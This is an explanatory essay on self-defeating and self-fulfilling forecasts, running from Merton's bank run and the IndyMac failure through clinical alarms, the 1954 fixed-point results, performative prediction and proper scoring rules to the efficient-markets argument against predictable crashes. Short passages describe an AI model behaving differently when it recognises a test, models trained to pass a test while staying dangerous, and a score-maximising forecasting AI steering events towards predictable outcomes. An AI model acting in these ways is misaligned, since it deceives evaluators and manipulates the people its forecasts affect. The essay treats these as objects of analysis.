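# Self-defeating warnings: Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and the arbitrage argument against predictable crashes

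## What a self-defeating warning is

A self-defeating warning becomes false or uninformative because people, institutions or AI systems react to it. For example, a health agency forecasts a wave of infections, the government closes schools and meeting places, and the wave stays small. Or drivers hear of a jam on the motorway, thousands of them take the back road, and the motorway clears. In both cases the forecast did not come true, even though the forecaster may have read the situation correctly.

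The American sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), an essay about the opposite case, in which a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. Computer scientists now call both cases performativity, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines as a causal influence of predictions on the thing they predict. Economists have argued about the problem since the 1920s, at first over whether anyone could publish a correct economic forecast, and later over money targets, policy models and stock market crashes. It has come up again with tests of AI systems, because the results change what developers do and how later models behave.

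### Storms and bank runs

Storm forecasts are largely free of the problem. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone it follows, with positions up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff measure the error as the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead and 162 at 120 hours. The comparison is fair because publishing a forecast doesn't change the storm's path, even if whole towns board up their windows and leave in response.

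This holds for the storm's path, but not for everything about the storm. A forecast of how many people a hurricane will kill can defeat itself, because people who believe it will leave. Whether a forecast can defeat itself therefore depends on whether its audience can change the quantity being forecast, not simply on whether it concerns nature or society.

Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, whereas a rumour that a bank is insolvent can make the bank fail. A bank lends out much of what its depositors have put in, so it cannot repay them all on the same day. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that would have survived for years without such a rumour. When its depositors hear one, they queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails within two days.

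A traffic warning tends to defeat itself, while a rumour about a bank tends to fulfil itself. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to how people respond to what they expect others to do. A driver who expects most others to take one road does better on the other, whereas a depositor who expects most others to withdraw does better to withdraw quickly too. A forecast that people believe therefore moves the outcome away from what was forecast when they want to do the opposite of the crowd, and towards it when they want to do the same.

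A warning's effect also depends on who hears it. Depositors who hear that their bank is in danger of a run may start one, but a central bank that is told privately, while it has money to lend, may prevent it.

### What can happen after a warning

Suppose an analyst warns that a bank will fail in the autumn, but the bank stays open. The analyst may have been wrong, but the warning may also have changed what happened. A warning can do this in three ways, which people often confuse.

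The simplest explanation is that someone acted on the warning and averted the danger. For example, the regulator made the bank's owners put in more money, and the bank survived. Much forecasting is meant to help people avert what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that people predict illness to cure it and poverty to relieve it.

The event may also still come, but at a different time. The failure of IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender with $32 billion in assets, is a disputed example. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to two federal regulators that he doubted IndyMac was viable, and the letter became public. According to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), depositors took out more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. The Office, IndyMac's supervisor,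 closed the bank on 11 July. It named the run as the immediate cause and complained that the letter had taken away the time IndyMac needed to recover.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) disagreed. It put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion and accepted that the run had affected the timing of the failure, but found that IndyMac was already on course for probable failure when the letter came out. The auditors have the stronger case. In March 2008, three months before the letter, the federal deposit insurer estimated that the bank needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to keep from failing. A supervisory official told the auditors that the letter had deterred a possible investor, but the head of that investment firm denied it when they asked him. The supervisor was also defending its own record. A rescuer might still have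 appeared if the run had not cut the bank's time short by weeks. On the auditors' account, though, the letter changed the date of a failure that was probably coming anyway, so a forecast that the bank would collapse in December would have been wrong only about the month.

The remaining possibility is that the signal stops carrying information, and IndyMac is a small example of this too. Regulators sorted banks partly by their capital ratio, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with the size and riskiness of its assets. A bank below 10% could not be in the top category, "well capitalized". The Inspector General's staff found that the supervisor had let IndyMac record $18 million from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March, though it arrived in May. The backdated entry kept IndyMac in the top category. One such entry does not make the ratio useless, but if every weak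 bank found a way to do the same, weak and strong banks would all report ratios above the line, and readers could no longer use the ratio to tell them apart.

Only this loss of information is a plain failure of the warning. If somebody averts the bank failure, the warning has achieved its purpose. If the bank fails early, that still supports the judgement that it was unsound, though this may not help depositors who relied on the predicted date. But when the ratio stops separating weak banks from strong ones, the danger remains and people can no longer use the ratio to detect it.

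### Why warnings are hard to score

An averted danger and a danger that never existed look the same to an observer, because in both cases an alarm sounded and nothing happened. Suppose an alarm sounds 100 times, and in 80 of those cases disaster would follow if nobody acted. People respond to every alarm and prevent 60 of the 80 disasters, so 20 still happen. Anyone who counts only alarms and disasters will report that the alarm is 20% reliable, when it is 80% reliable.

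If r is the share of alarms that are justified and e is the share of real dangers that action averts, then disasters follow a share r × (1 − e) of alarms. In this example, that is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.2. An alarm that was right only 20 times in 100, and that nobody acted on, would leave the same record. So would an alarm that was right every time and led people to avert 80 dangers out of 100. The record is a single number, so it can't determine both r and e. The alarm also looks less reliable as the response improves. If people learned to avert 76 of the 80 dangers, the same alarm would look 4% reliable.

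Self-defeating warnings occur in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts which patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will suffer a collapse in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high score give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and a later audit finds that the program overestimated the risk. The programs that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore be rated the least accurate, and a hospital that trusts the audit may switch off one that was saving lives.

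A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, looks accurate even though it helped cause the outcome. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' illustrations, a program puts a transplant patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so the patient goes without and dies, and the program appears to have been right. When its makers retrain it on cases like this one, its estimate for such patients falls to zero. Merton had noticed that whoever spread the rumour about the bank in his example could likewise point to its failure and claim to have been right all along.

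To evaluate an alarm, we need to know what happens when it sounds and nobody acts on it. The most direct way to find out is to silence some alarms at random. Medical statisticians call the patients whose alarms are silenced a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines a design in which a computer calculates a risk score for every patient, but doctors do not see the scores of those in the hold-out set. These patients can still have any treatment their doctors would ordinarily choose, so their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care, without the influence of the score.

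If 20 of the 100 alarms are silenced at random, about 16 disasters should follow those 20, which is the true 80% rate, though with so few cases chance could easily move the count by three or four. The other 80 alarms sound as usual, and about 16 disasters follow them too, a rate of 20%. The gap between the two rates measures the warnings' effect. The same test would expose an alarm that had stopped carrying information, because disasters would then be no more common after a silenced alarm than on days when nothing triggered the alarm. Observers would have to keep watching long enough to catch disasters that the warning had only postponed.

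The difficulty is that people could have averted 12 of the 16 disasters in the silenced group if they had heard the alarm. Few hospitals would accept that harm when they already believed in the treatment, and nobody can run the experiment on a national banking system. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) considers the alternative of setting in advance what doctors must do at each level of risk, so that analysts at least know how doctors reacted. This takes the decision away from the doctors, which many hospitals would not want either.

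Often only weaker evidence is available. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently staff follow an alarm's advice, since a poor score for the alarm may be a sign of success if everyone followed it. One can also compare places that acted on a warning with places that did not, but these usually differ in other ways. Records from before the warning, such as the March analysis of IndyMac, also give some evidence of what would have happened without the letter.

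The example of the 100 alarms treats each danger as either real or absent, but many alarms report a probability. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes a hospital alert that fires when a patient's risk passes 5%. A patient just over that line would escape harm about 19 times in 20 even if no doctor responded, and the alert would still have been right to fire. Checking such an alert means comparing the stated risk with the rate of harm among patients for whom nobody acted on it, so this also requires evidence about untreated cases.

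Forecasters can help by stating what response they assume. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. The forecaster publishes two forecasts, one of many infections if the government does nothing and one of few infections if it imposes social distancing. Both can be correct, but the government will read them and choose distancing, so only the second can be checked against what happens. The first may matter more, since it was the reason for acting, and readers have to judge its accuracy from other evidence.

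### Terms, and three arguments from economics

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Regulators, for example, used the capital ratio in place of a bank's ability to survive losses. A proxy becomes a target when someone is rewarded for moving it or obliged to control it. A policy rule is an authority's regular way of responding to the state of the world, such as a central bank's practice of raising interest rates whenever inflation passes 3%. Arbitrage is trading that profits from a mispricing and so tends to remove it. If wheat is cheap in one town and expensive in the next, merchants who buy it in the first town and sell it in the second will bring the prices together. Strictly, the word covers only riskless trades, but the looser use includes bets that can lose money, such as a bet that an overpriced share will fall.

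Three arguments in economics depend on reactions of this sort, but differ in who reacts. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control, because the people or firms being controlled change what they do. The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, is that a model fitted to past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy rule, because the public adjusts to the rule. The efficient-markets argument is that nobody can reliably forecast a crash for a later date, because traders who believed the forecast would sell at once and bring the price down early.

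An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. A bad result is a warning, and the developer may respond by adding safeguards that work, delaying the release, or training the next model until it passes that particular test but remains just as dangerous. Unlike a hurricane or a capital ratio, the model itself may also react, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the test.

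## 1928 to 1954: whether a published forecast can be correct

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that a published economic forecast defeats itself if enough people believe it. He wrote the book during a stay at Harvard, partly as an attack on the methods of the Harvard Economic Service, which was then selling forecasts to American businesses for $100 a year. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that the Harvard forecasters looked for, and that any widely accepted forecast sets off reactions that "doom it to failure". Better statistics might in time deal with the complexity, but they would not stop people from reacting to the forecast.

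### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern took his illustration from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is escaping by train from Professor Moriarty, a criminal as clever as he is. If Moriarty expects him to ride to Dover, the end of the line, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait there instead, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning continues without end. Morgenstern believed that economic forecasters faced the same problem, and that the larger number of people in a real economy made it worse.

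The chase is unusual, though, because Holmes has only two options and wants to do the opposite of whatever is forecast. Suppose a newspaper forecast where he would get off, and he knew that Moriarty would read it. He would choose the other station, so either forecast would be false. A farmer who reads that wheat will be cheap next year may plant a little less, which raises the price a little, but he has no wish to prove the forecaster wrong. Morgenstern had found a situation in which no published forecast is correct, but it doesn't follow that every economic forecast is in that situation.

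Even Holmes's choice can be forecast correctly if he makes it by tossing a coin. Moriarty then has only an even chance of catching him, and a newspaper that put the chance of Dover at 50% would be right. Choosing at random became a central idea of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann helped to found the subject with their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which uses the Holmes example again. According to Friedman, Morgenstern regarded it as a natural outgrowth of his 1928 book.

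### The Harvard warning of 1929

The Harvard service drew three curves, for speculation, business and money. Its analysts expected business to decline six to twelve months after speculation did. In the summer of 1929, the story goes, a statistical assistant was alarmed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, saw nothing in the state of business to justify such a forecast. He also feared that a gloomy report from such an influential service could damage the markets and the economy, so he kept the finding out of print. The stock market crashed in October, and the Great Depression followed.

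Crum told this story to Harvard's graduate economics club. James Tobin, a member who later became a well-known economist at Yale, repeated it, and Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986) published it in *Forecasting the Depression*. They checked it against the service's records and found only mild support. On the graph, all three curves seem to turn after the crash, not before it. The speculation curve did fall by more than 10% between March and June 1929, which would have looked serious at the time. But two other share price indices show no such fall, so the drop may have been a quirk of the Harvard data.

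The service's weekly letters also fit the story badly. In April 1929 the staff forecast some recession and perhaps a long decline in share prices, and in May they reported that signs of recession were accumulating, so they were evidently willing to print bad news. By September the tone was milder. On 21 December, two months after the crash, they called a depression improbable and forecast a recovery in the spring. They probably did not expect a depression, though they may have been hiding their real opinion throughout. When Fair and colleagues analysed the service's data with modern statistical methods, they found nothing to suggest that its optimism was unwarranted.

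Crum may well have overruled an assistant, but he would not have needed a special reason to do so. *Futures Past* (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, 2020) reports that the Harvard group relied less and less on its curves in the early 1920s, after they gave poor forecasts, and relied instead on what manufacturers, bankers and US Federal Reserve officials told it about their plans, so setting a chart aside was ordinary practice. The only evidence that Crum feared the effect of publication is his own word.

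If he did, Crum worried that a forecast would come true because people believed it, whereas Morgenstern worried that it would fail for that reason. Merton called these self-fulfilling and suicidal prophecies. It was still an open question whether a forecaster who foresaw people's reaction could allow for it and publish a number that would turn out to be correct.

### The answer of 1954

Two papers of 1954 argued that a published forecast can be correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon wrote about election polls. Palacio-Vera reads both papers as replies to the debate Merton had started, although Simon said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

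Both papers rely on what we can call a reaction function, the rule that gives the outcome for each forecast that might be published. If a forecaster publishes a price P, suppliers plan their production around it, and the market price becomes R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and such a P is called a fixed point because it still holds after everyone has reacted to it. In an election, P would be a candidate's forecast share of the vote, and voters might move towards the leader or the underdog after reading it.

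A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees at least one fixed point if the outcome stays within set limits and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

When the forecast is a single probability, a graph of the reaction function shows why this works. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, both running from 0% to 100%. A forecast is correct where the two are equal, which is along the diagonal. The reaction function starts on or above the diagonal, because the resulting probability can't be below 0%, and ends on or below it, because that probability can't exceed 100%. An unbroken line between those two points must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

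Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty was private prediction, or working out what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Economists later built a similar fixed point into their models of the public and called it rational expectations.

### A regulator who reads the forecast

Suppose the risk of a financial crash is 80% if the regulator does nothing and 10% if it takes full action. If a is the strength of the action, from 0 to 1, the risk is 0.8 − 0.7a.

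Suppose first that the regulator takes full action when the published forecast is 50% or more, and otherwise does nothing. A forecast below 50% is too low, because the risk stays at 80%, and a forecast of 50% or more is too high, because the regulator's action cuts the risk to 10%. No published number is correct, however well the forecaster understands the economy. Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because the risk jumps from 80% to 10% at the threshold. The same problem can arise when regulators act on a market price instead of a forecast.

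Now suppose the regulator matches the strength of its action to the forecast, so a forecast of 30% brings 30% of full action. The correct forecast p must satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.7p, which gives p = 0.8/1.7, or about 47%. The regulator then takes about 47% of full action, which brings the risk to about 47%.

A fixed point can exist and still be of little use, because a small error in locating it can make the published forecast wrong by much more. Suppose the regulator does nothing up to a forecast of 45%, then increases its action at a constant rate until it reaches full strength at 55%. This reaction function is continuous, and its fixed point is about 49.4%. But between 45% and 55%, each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by seven points. If a forecaster publishes 50.4%, one point above the fixed point, the actual risk will be about 42%.

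### Objections to the 1954 result

The forecaster has to know the reaction function, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If the regulator in the example gives the forecast half the weight, so that a forecast of 30% leads to 15% of full action, the correct forecast rises from 47% to about 59%. A forecaster who publishes 47%, believing that the regulator trusts it fully, will be about 17 points too low. The correct forecast is different for every degree of trust, and the forecaster may never find it.

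According to Palacio-Vera, Kurt Rothschild extended the 1954 analysis in 1964 to farm prices that swing from year to year because farmers plant too much after high prices and too little after low ones. The swings die away if the forecasts are perfect and the market is otherwise stable, but the price never settles at its equilibrium if farmers act on imperfect forecasts.

Palacio-Vera's own model builds on the difference between people who do the opposite of the crowd, like drivers avoiding a jam, and people who follow it, like depositors in a bank run. Where enough people do the opposite, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe the forecast, because people also learn from their mistakes. Where nearly everyone follows the crowd, the possibility of a correct public forecast depends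 mainly on whether people trust the forecaster. This result is more hopeful than the objection about knowledge, but it relies on people revising their expectations over several rounds, which a single crash does not allow.

Another difficulty is that Simon's proof treats the result of an election as a continuous quantity, although votes come in whole numbers. In an electorate of a million, this matters little if different voters respond to different levels of the forecast. Each vote moves the result by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so some forecast will be correct for all practical purposes. But if many voters respond to the same level, for example by abandoning a candidate once the forecast puts her below 50%, they behave like the regulator with a threshold, and there may be no forecast that is even approximately correct. Which kind of electorate a forecaster faces has to be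 established from evidence, not mathematics.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question from a single market to a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The positive result of 1954 therefore does not always hold for a forecaster who uses all the available data.

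### Correct forecasts that are not the most useful

A correct forecast may not be the best one to publish. If the regulator acts in proportion to the forecast, a forecast of 47% is correct but leaves a 47% risk of a crash. A forecast of 100% would bring full action and cut the risk to 10%. It would be wrong by 90 points but far better for the public, at least if full action has few drawbacks. This would probably not work for long, because the regulator would learn to discount the forecasts. It would be more honest to publish two conditional forecasts of the kind Boeken and colleagues describe: 80% without action and 10% with full action. The regulator could then see what its action would achieve, which it cannot see from the single figure of 47%.

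There may also be several correct forecasts with very different consequences. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that number, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once they have reacted. A newspaper that keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting risk will end up at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. Accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one to the other, though depositors would prefer 10%.

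### Retraining a model on its own effects

Computer scientists took up the problem because prediction programs now influence the data they learn from. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, set out a general theory in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*, in 2020. In one of their examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges those it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank trains its next model on the new records, those records partly reflect the effects of the old model.

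The 2020 paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data it has produced leaves it unchanged. This is a fixed point for models instead of single forecasts. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error, with each judged on the data it would produce. Stable and optimal models can differ, as a simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows.

Suppose a borrower's risk of default is 60% plus one fifth of whatever the bank forecasts. A forecast of 75% is stable, because 60% plus 15% is 75%. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, this forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the risk to only 76.7%, so it is less accurate as a statement of the risk. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it pushes default closer to certain and so makes the outcome easier to predict. The bank can therefore improve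 its score by overstating the risk, which harms the borrower.

The paper also shows that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most they can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the least the error measure curves around its minimum, and β is the most its slope can change for each unit of change in the model or the data. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

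For the squared error of one published probability, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The regulator whose action matches the forecast meets this condition, because each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by 0.7 points, which makes ε 0.7. If a forecaster starts at 80% and then always publishes the risk that followed the last forecast, the next forecasts are 24%, 63%, 36%, 55%, 42% and 51%, and they converge on 47%. With the regulator who steps up its action between 45% and 55%, ε is 7, and the same procedure soon swings between 80% and 10% indefinitely. With a sharp threshold, no forecast equals the risk that follows it, so the procedure cannot settle. The 2020 paper includes such a case, in which retraining gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end.

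The paper shows that the greatest possible distance between stable and optimal models shrinks in proportion to ε, so every stable model is close to an optimal one when people react only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that a stable model can be far from optimal when people react strongly. A bank therefore can't assume that its model is good just because retraining no longer changes it.

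### Rewarding an honest forecaster

Forecasters are usually scored on their predictions. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best average score for stating their true belief about a probability, provided they can't influence the outcome. In the borrower example the forecast does influence the outcome, and a forecast of 83.3% scores better than the honest 75%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief earns the best average score) can fail in this way, even with only one fixed point. If the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random in a reasonable way, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never correct. They were concerned with proposals for safer AI systems that would only make forecasts and not act. Such a system, if trained to maximise its score, could still steer events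 towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 randomly generated reaction functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, with distance measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The reaction functions were simple and linear, so the figures indicate that the problem can be substantial but don't estimate its size in any real market.

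A better scoring rule helps when there are only two possible outcomes, such as a crash or no crash. If we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence events, we can design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as we like. But the rewards become very uneven. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

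They suggest changing what the forecaster tries to achieve. A forecaster who treats the public's reaction as given, corrects the forecast and repeats has no incentive to steer the outcome, and under suitable conditions reaches a fixed point. A prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen, also comes close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters, who predict what would happen under each available action. An earlier proof showed that such forecasts from a single expert can't reliably lead a decision-maker to the best action, but competition between forecasters removes this limit.

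### Forecasts drawn at random

These results don't cover the many decisions that involve a threshold. Schools, for example, often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed line. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, by Perdomo, proves that accurate forecasting is possible even in these cases, provided that the forecaster may choose the published number partly at random. The proof allows any jumps in the reaction function and requires only that the outcome stay within known limits.

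In Perdomo's analysis, an "accurate" forecaster passes every check on a given list. Each check gives more weight to some cases or forecasts than to others, and a forecaster passes it if the weighted average of the errors, outcome minus forecast, is close to zero. In symbols, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) must be close to zero for every check c, where x is what the forecaster knows about the case, p is the published forecast and y is the outcome. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out.

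In the first stage of the method, a learning program publishes a series of forecasts and adjusts its rule after each outcome. In the second, the finished forecaster makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from those used in the first stage. People respond to the number they see, so each draw can produce a different reaction.

This gives an answer even for the regulator who takes full action at 50%. The forecaster publishes 49.9% in four cases out of seven, which leaves the risk at 80%, and 50% in the other three, which cuts it to 10%. The forecasts are accurate on average, because they average about 50% and crashes follow half of them. They also pass any check whose weight changes only gradually with the forecast, since such a check hardly distinguishes 49.9% from 50%. But sorting the record by the exact number published would show that crashes followed 80% of the 49.9% forecasts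 and 10% of the 50% forecasts.

The forecaster also needs many rounds in which people react the same way. Even with only one check, Perdomo's general bound guarantees an average error within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, only after several thousand rounds. A school system or a lender may have that many cases, but no regulator has overseen several thousand financial crashes.

Perdomo's own example shows a further problem. The event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher, so no single number is correct. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is accurate on average and passes every check that varies smoothly with the forecast. But the event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the largest that any forecast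 could produce here. A forecaster who always published 0% would be off by one point, but the average squared error would be only 0.01, because that forecast makes the event very unlikely. Always publishing 100% would score just as well by making the event almost certain. If the event is a crash, a forecaster judged by this score has no reason to prefer preventing it to causing it.

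## From 1965: the argument that a predictable crash would be traded away

A forecast of share prices differs from most other forecasts because its readers can trade on it. Suppose everyone learns that a share now selling at 100 will fall to 60 on day 30. The price will then fall on day 29, because nobody will pay much more than 60 for a share that will be worth 60 the next day. Traders can foresee this too, so nobody will pay much more than 60 on day 28 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price falls today.

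Publishing the forecast brought the crash forward but did not prevent it, so the forecast was wrong only about the date. In the terms of the 1954 papers, "the price will drop on day 30" is therefore not a fixed point, but "the price will be 60 on day 30" is, because it is still correct after everyone has sold.

Many economists conclude that nobody can reliably forecast a crash. Their argument rests on the efficient-markets hypothesis, which Paul Samuelson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Eugene Fama at the University of Chicago set out separately in 1965.

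### Samuelson's proof and Fama's hypothesis

Samuelson published his version of the argument in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015). Delcey writes in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that Samuelson had probably worked it out by the end of the 1950s but hesitated to publish such a simple result. The argument concerns futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell a commodity such as wheat on a later date at a price fixed now.

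On the day a contract matures, its price must equal the market price of wheat, because otherwise traders could profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other. Before then, nobody knows what wheat will cost that day. Samuelson assumed that competition pushes the contract's price to the average of the possible wheat prices, weighted by their probabilities given what traders know. He then used the rule of probability that today's best estimate of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate. If Y(t) is the contract's price on day t and I(t) is the information traders have that day, then E[Y(t+1) | I(t)] = Y(t). The expected change in price is zero, and mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

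Suppose wheat will cost either 80 or 120 at harvest, with equal probability, so the contract trades at 100. A weather report is due tomorrow. A good report would raise the chance of the low price to 75% and take the contract to 90, while a bad one would take it to 110. The price will move tomorrow, but the two moves are equally likely and average to zero. If someone could show today that the report would be bad, the price would rise to 110 today.

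Samuelson also covered the case in which prices rise by a constant average percentage, and in 1973 he extended the proof to shares whose price equals the expected value of their future dividends. The theorem shows what follows if traders know the right probabilities and use them. Samuelson did not think he had shown that real markets behave this way, and Delcey quotes him as saying that the theorem "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well".

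Fama set out to explain data in which share prices seemed to move at random. He suggested that skilled traders compete to find any systematic gap between a share's price and the company's prospects, and that their trading closes the gap. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defined an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" the available information, a definition economists still use.

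He pointed out that nobody can test this definition without first specifying the return investors normally require. His "fair game" model therefore subtracts the expected return from the actual one and assumes that the remainder averages zero, whatever available information a trader uses to predict it. If so, no trading rule based on that information can beat the normal return on average. Any test of the model also tests the assumed normal return, so if the test fails, either could be wrong.

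Fama distinguished three kinds of information: past prices, obviously public information, and facts that only a few people know. The hypothesis implies that prices respond at once to a published crash warning, because it is public. A bank supervisor's confidential warning is private, and Fama reported limited evidence that people with private information could profit from it. He called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true.

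The fair game model permits some forecasting because it restricts only the average return, whereas the stricter "random walk" model requires the whole range of possible returns to stay the same. The chance of a very large fall can therefore change in ways that everyone can see. Fama noted that the expected return on some shares may even be negative. Investors may accept a small expected loss on a share that tends to rise when the rest of the market falls, because it works like insurance. The model does exclude forecasts that let traders earn more than the normal return, and a reliable forecast of a general crash would usually do that.

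### Lucas and the regulators

In the summer of 2009, less than a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, many people were asking why economists had not foreseen the financial crisis. Robert Lucas, after whom the Lucas critique is named, replied in *The Economist* with *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009). He wrote that economists would never have models that forecast sudden falls in the value of financial assets. If someone had a formula that reliably forecast crises a week ahead, it would become public information and prices would fall a week earlier.

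He concluded that governments should not try to deal with crises by finding central bankers and regulators who can spot bubbles and puncture them. "If these people exist, we will not be able to afford them," he wrote, presumably because they could earn far more by trading.

Lucas also defended a forecast that critics had mocked. In the summer of 2007, Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had presented reassuring simulations of the effects of falling house prices. Lucas said the simulations showed what to expect if no financial crisis occurred, and were reasonable on that assumption. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, and Mishkin's may well have been correct. But it was no use as a warning of a crisis, because it assumed there would not be one.

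Lucas's argument about timing is stronger than his conclusion about regulators. In his remark about pay, he assumes that recognising a bubble is worth as much to a trader as to a central bank. A trader needs to know roughly when the price will fall, and must have enough money to wait until it does. A regulator who thinks that houses cost a third too much can make banks hold more capital now, which will help whether prices fall in one year or in five. So someone could recognise bubbles well enough to help a central bank, yet be unable to make a fortune from it. Supervisors can also inspect banks' loan records, which outside traders can't see.

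### What the argument assumes

The price falls today only if traders know about the forecast and believe it. Suppose they give it only a 25% chance of being right. If they care only about average returns, the price drops from 100 to 90, because a 25% chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 10. If the forecast is right, the price then falls from 90 to 60 on day 30. So a forecaster whom most people ignore can be right about both the fall and its date. Lucas wrote of a *reliable* formula, and a formula that had worked many times would attract believers. But crashes are rare, so it could take a forecaster a lifetime to build such a record.

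Traders may also come to believe a forecast gradually. If their confidence rises from 25% to 50% and then to 75%, the price goes from 90 to 80 and then to 70, and there may never be a one-day fall large enough to call a crash. Smith (2011), in the blog post *Has Steve Williamson proved that our Universe is non-causal?*, argues that the information needed to predict a crisis would probably build up slowly, so prices would fall slowly too and there would be no crisis.

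The forecast must also give a date, or at least a narrow range of dates. Traders profit from an expected fall by selling short. They borrow a share, sell it for 100, buy one back for 60 after the fall and return it to the lender. If borrowing the share costs 3 a year, the trade earns almost the full 40 if the fall comes next month, but loses money if it takes 14 years. So even if a share is worth only 60, selling it short may be a bad trade unless the trader knows roughly when the price will fall.

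The traders must also be able to bear the risk of waiting. A trader who can keep a short position open for 30 days will profit from the fall on day 30 even if nobody else acts sooner, but one who might have to close the position after a week needs the price to fall within that week. That depends on whether other traders have heard the forecast and whether they think others have heard it. The day-by-day argument at the start of this section assumed that everyone knew the forecast, that everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on for as many steps as there were days.

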